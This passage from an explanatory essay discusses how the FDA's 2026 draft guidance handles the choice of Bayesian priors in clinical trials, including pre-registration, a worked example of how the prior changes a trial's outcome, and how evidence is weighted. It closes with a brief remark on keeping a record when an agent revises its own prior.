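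Sets of priors are least helpful for inferring goals. Suppose a chess player wants to win under one prior in the set and wants to lose under another. Any move that is better under the first prior is worse under the second, so a helper that recommended a move only when it was better under all its priors could never advise him.

### Fixing the prior in advance

When a choice of prior is unavoidable, the people it affects can at least ask that it be made publicly and before anyone sees the results. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed rules of this kind in January 2026. Its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, recommends that companies fully specify and justify the prior in the trial's protocol, but it does not bind them.

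A simple case shows why the timing matters. Suppose a trial estimates a drug's benefit at 1.8 standard errors above zero, and success requires a posterior probability of at least 97.5% that the drug works. The table compares a flat prior with two normal priors that have a standard deviation of 2, measured in standard errors of the trial:

| Prior for the benefit | Probability that the drug works | Result |
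|---|---|---|
| Flat | 96.4% | Failure |
| Sceptical, with mean 0 | 94.6% | Failure |
| Favourable, with mean 2 | 98.0% | Success |

A company that could choose the prior after seeing the estimate would obviously prefer the one that gave it the most favourable result. If it has to commit beforehand, it can still propose a favourable prior, but it must defend that proposal to reviewers who do not know the result either.

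The draft does not try to solve this by requiring an objective prior. It states that a lack of information can be expressed in several ways and that "no single approach is universally preferred to others". It also warns that such priors may not be invariant and can have a large effect when the data contain little information about a parameter. Companies may base informative priors on earlier trials, as the maker of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, did before the drug's approval in 2022. They should set criteria for including earlier studies before searching for them, and show that they have not picked the favourable ones.

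How much weight the earlier evidence should get remains a matter of judgement. The FDA gives the example of a drug that works in adults. If the prior for a trial in children used the adult results at full strength, it would often outweigh the results from the children. Companies should therefore usually give such evidence less weight, but the draft lists several methods for doing so and leaves companies to justify their choice case by case.

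The draft mostly follows Jeffrey in separating the prior, which is supposed to summarise information, from the success criterion, which can take account of harm. A trial succeeds if the probability that the benefit exceeds some minimum is above a threshold. The minimum and the threshold can both depend on how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. By the formula for Rudner's argument, a threshold of 97.5% makes sense if approving a useless drug is 39 times as bad as rejecting a useful one.

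But the division is not strict. The draft also allows a sceptical prior as an alternative to a stricter decision rule in some trials. In the example above, a drug passes under the sceptical prior with a 97.5% threshold exactly when it passes under the flat prior with a 98.6% threshold. Someone who sees only which drugs pass cannot tell whether the reviewers doubted the drug or feared the consequences of a mistake. This is a strong reason to publish the prior and the threshold separately.

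Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026), in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, welcome the draft but share the worry about favourable priors. They propose that companies should state the prior clearly and that readers should be able to assess its influence on the result. In the draft, the FDA already asks for planned analyses with a range of reasonable alternative priors. These would show that the drug in the table passes under only one of the three priors.

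*Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the drug companies' US trade association objects to the paperwork required to justify priors. The association says it could discourage the use of noninformative priors, even though they contain less information to justify, and wants separate expectations for each type of prior. That seems reasonable for a large trial with one main unknown, but a prior that looks uninformative can still decide the result when there are many unknowns or few patients.

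Committing to a prior in advance is also risky, because the prior may turn out to be badly wrong. Gelman and colleagues say analysts should re-examine both the prior and the data model when the data arrive, and may need to revise either. Revision restores some of the freedom that the protocol removed, so analysts should keep the original analysis on record beside the new one. A drug trial has one main question and a regulator who can compare the two analyses. An agent that revises its own prior while it works would need someone to keep and check that record, and the protocol could not list in advance every question the agent will face.
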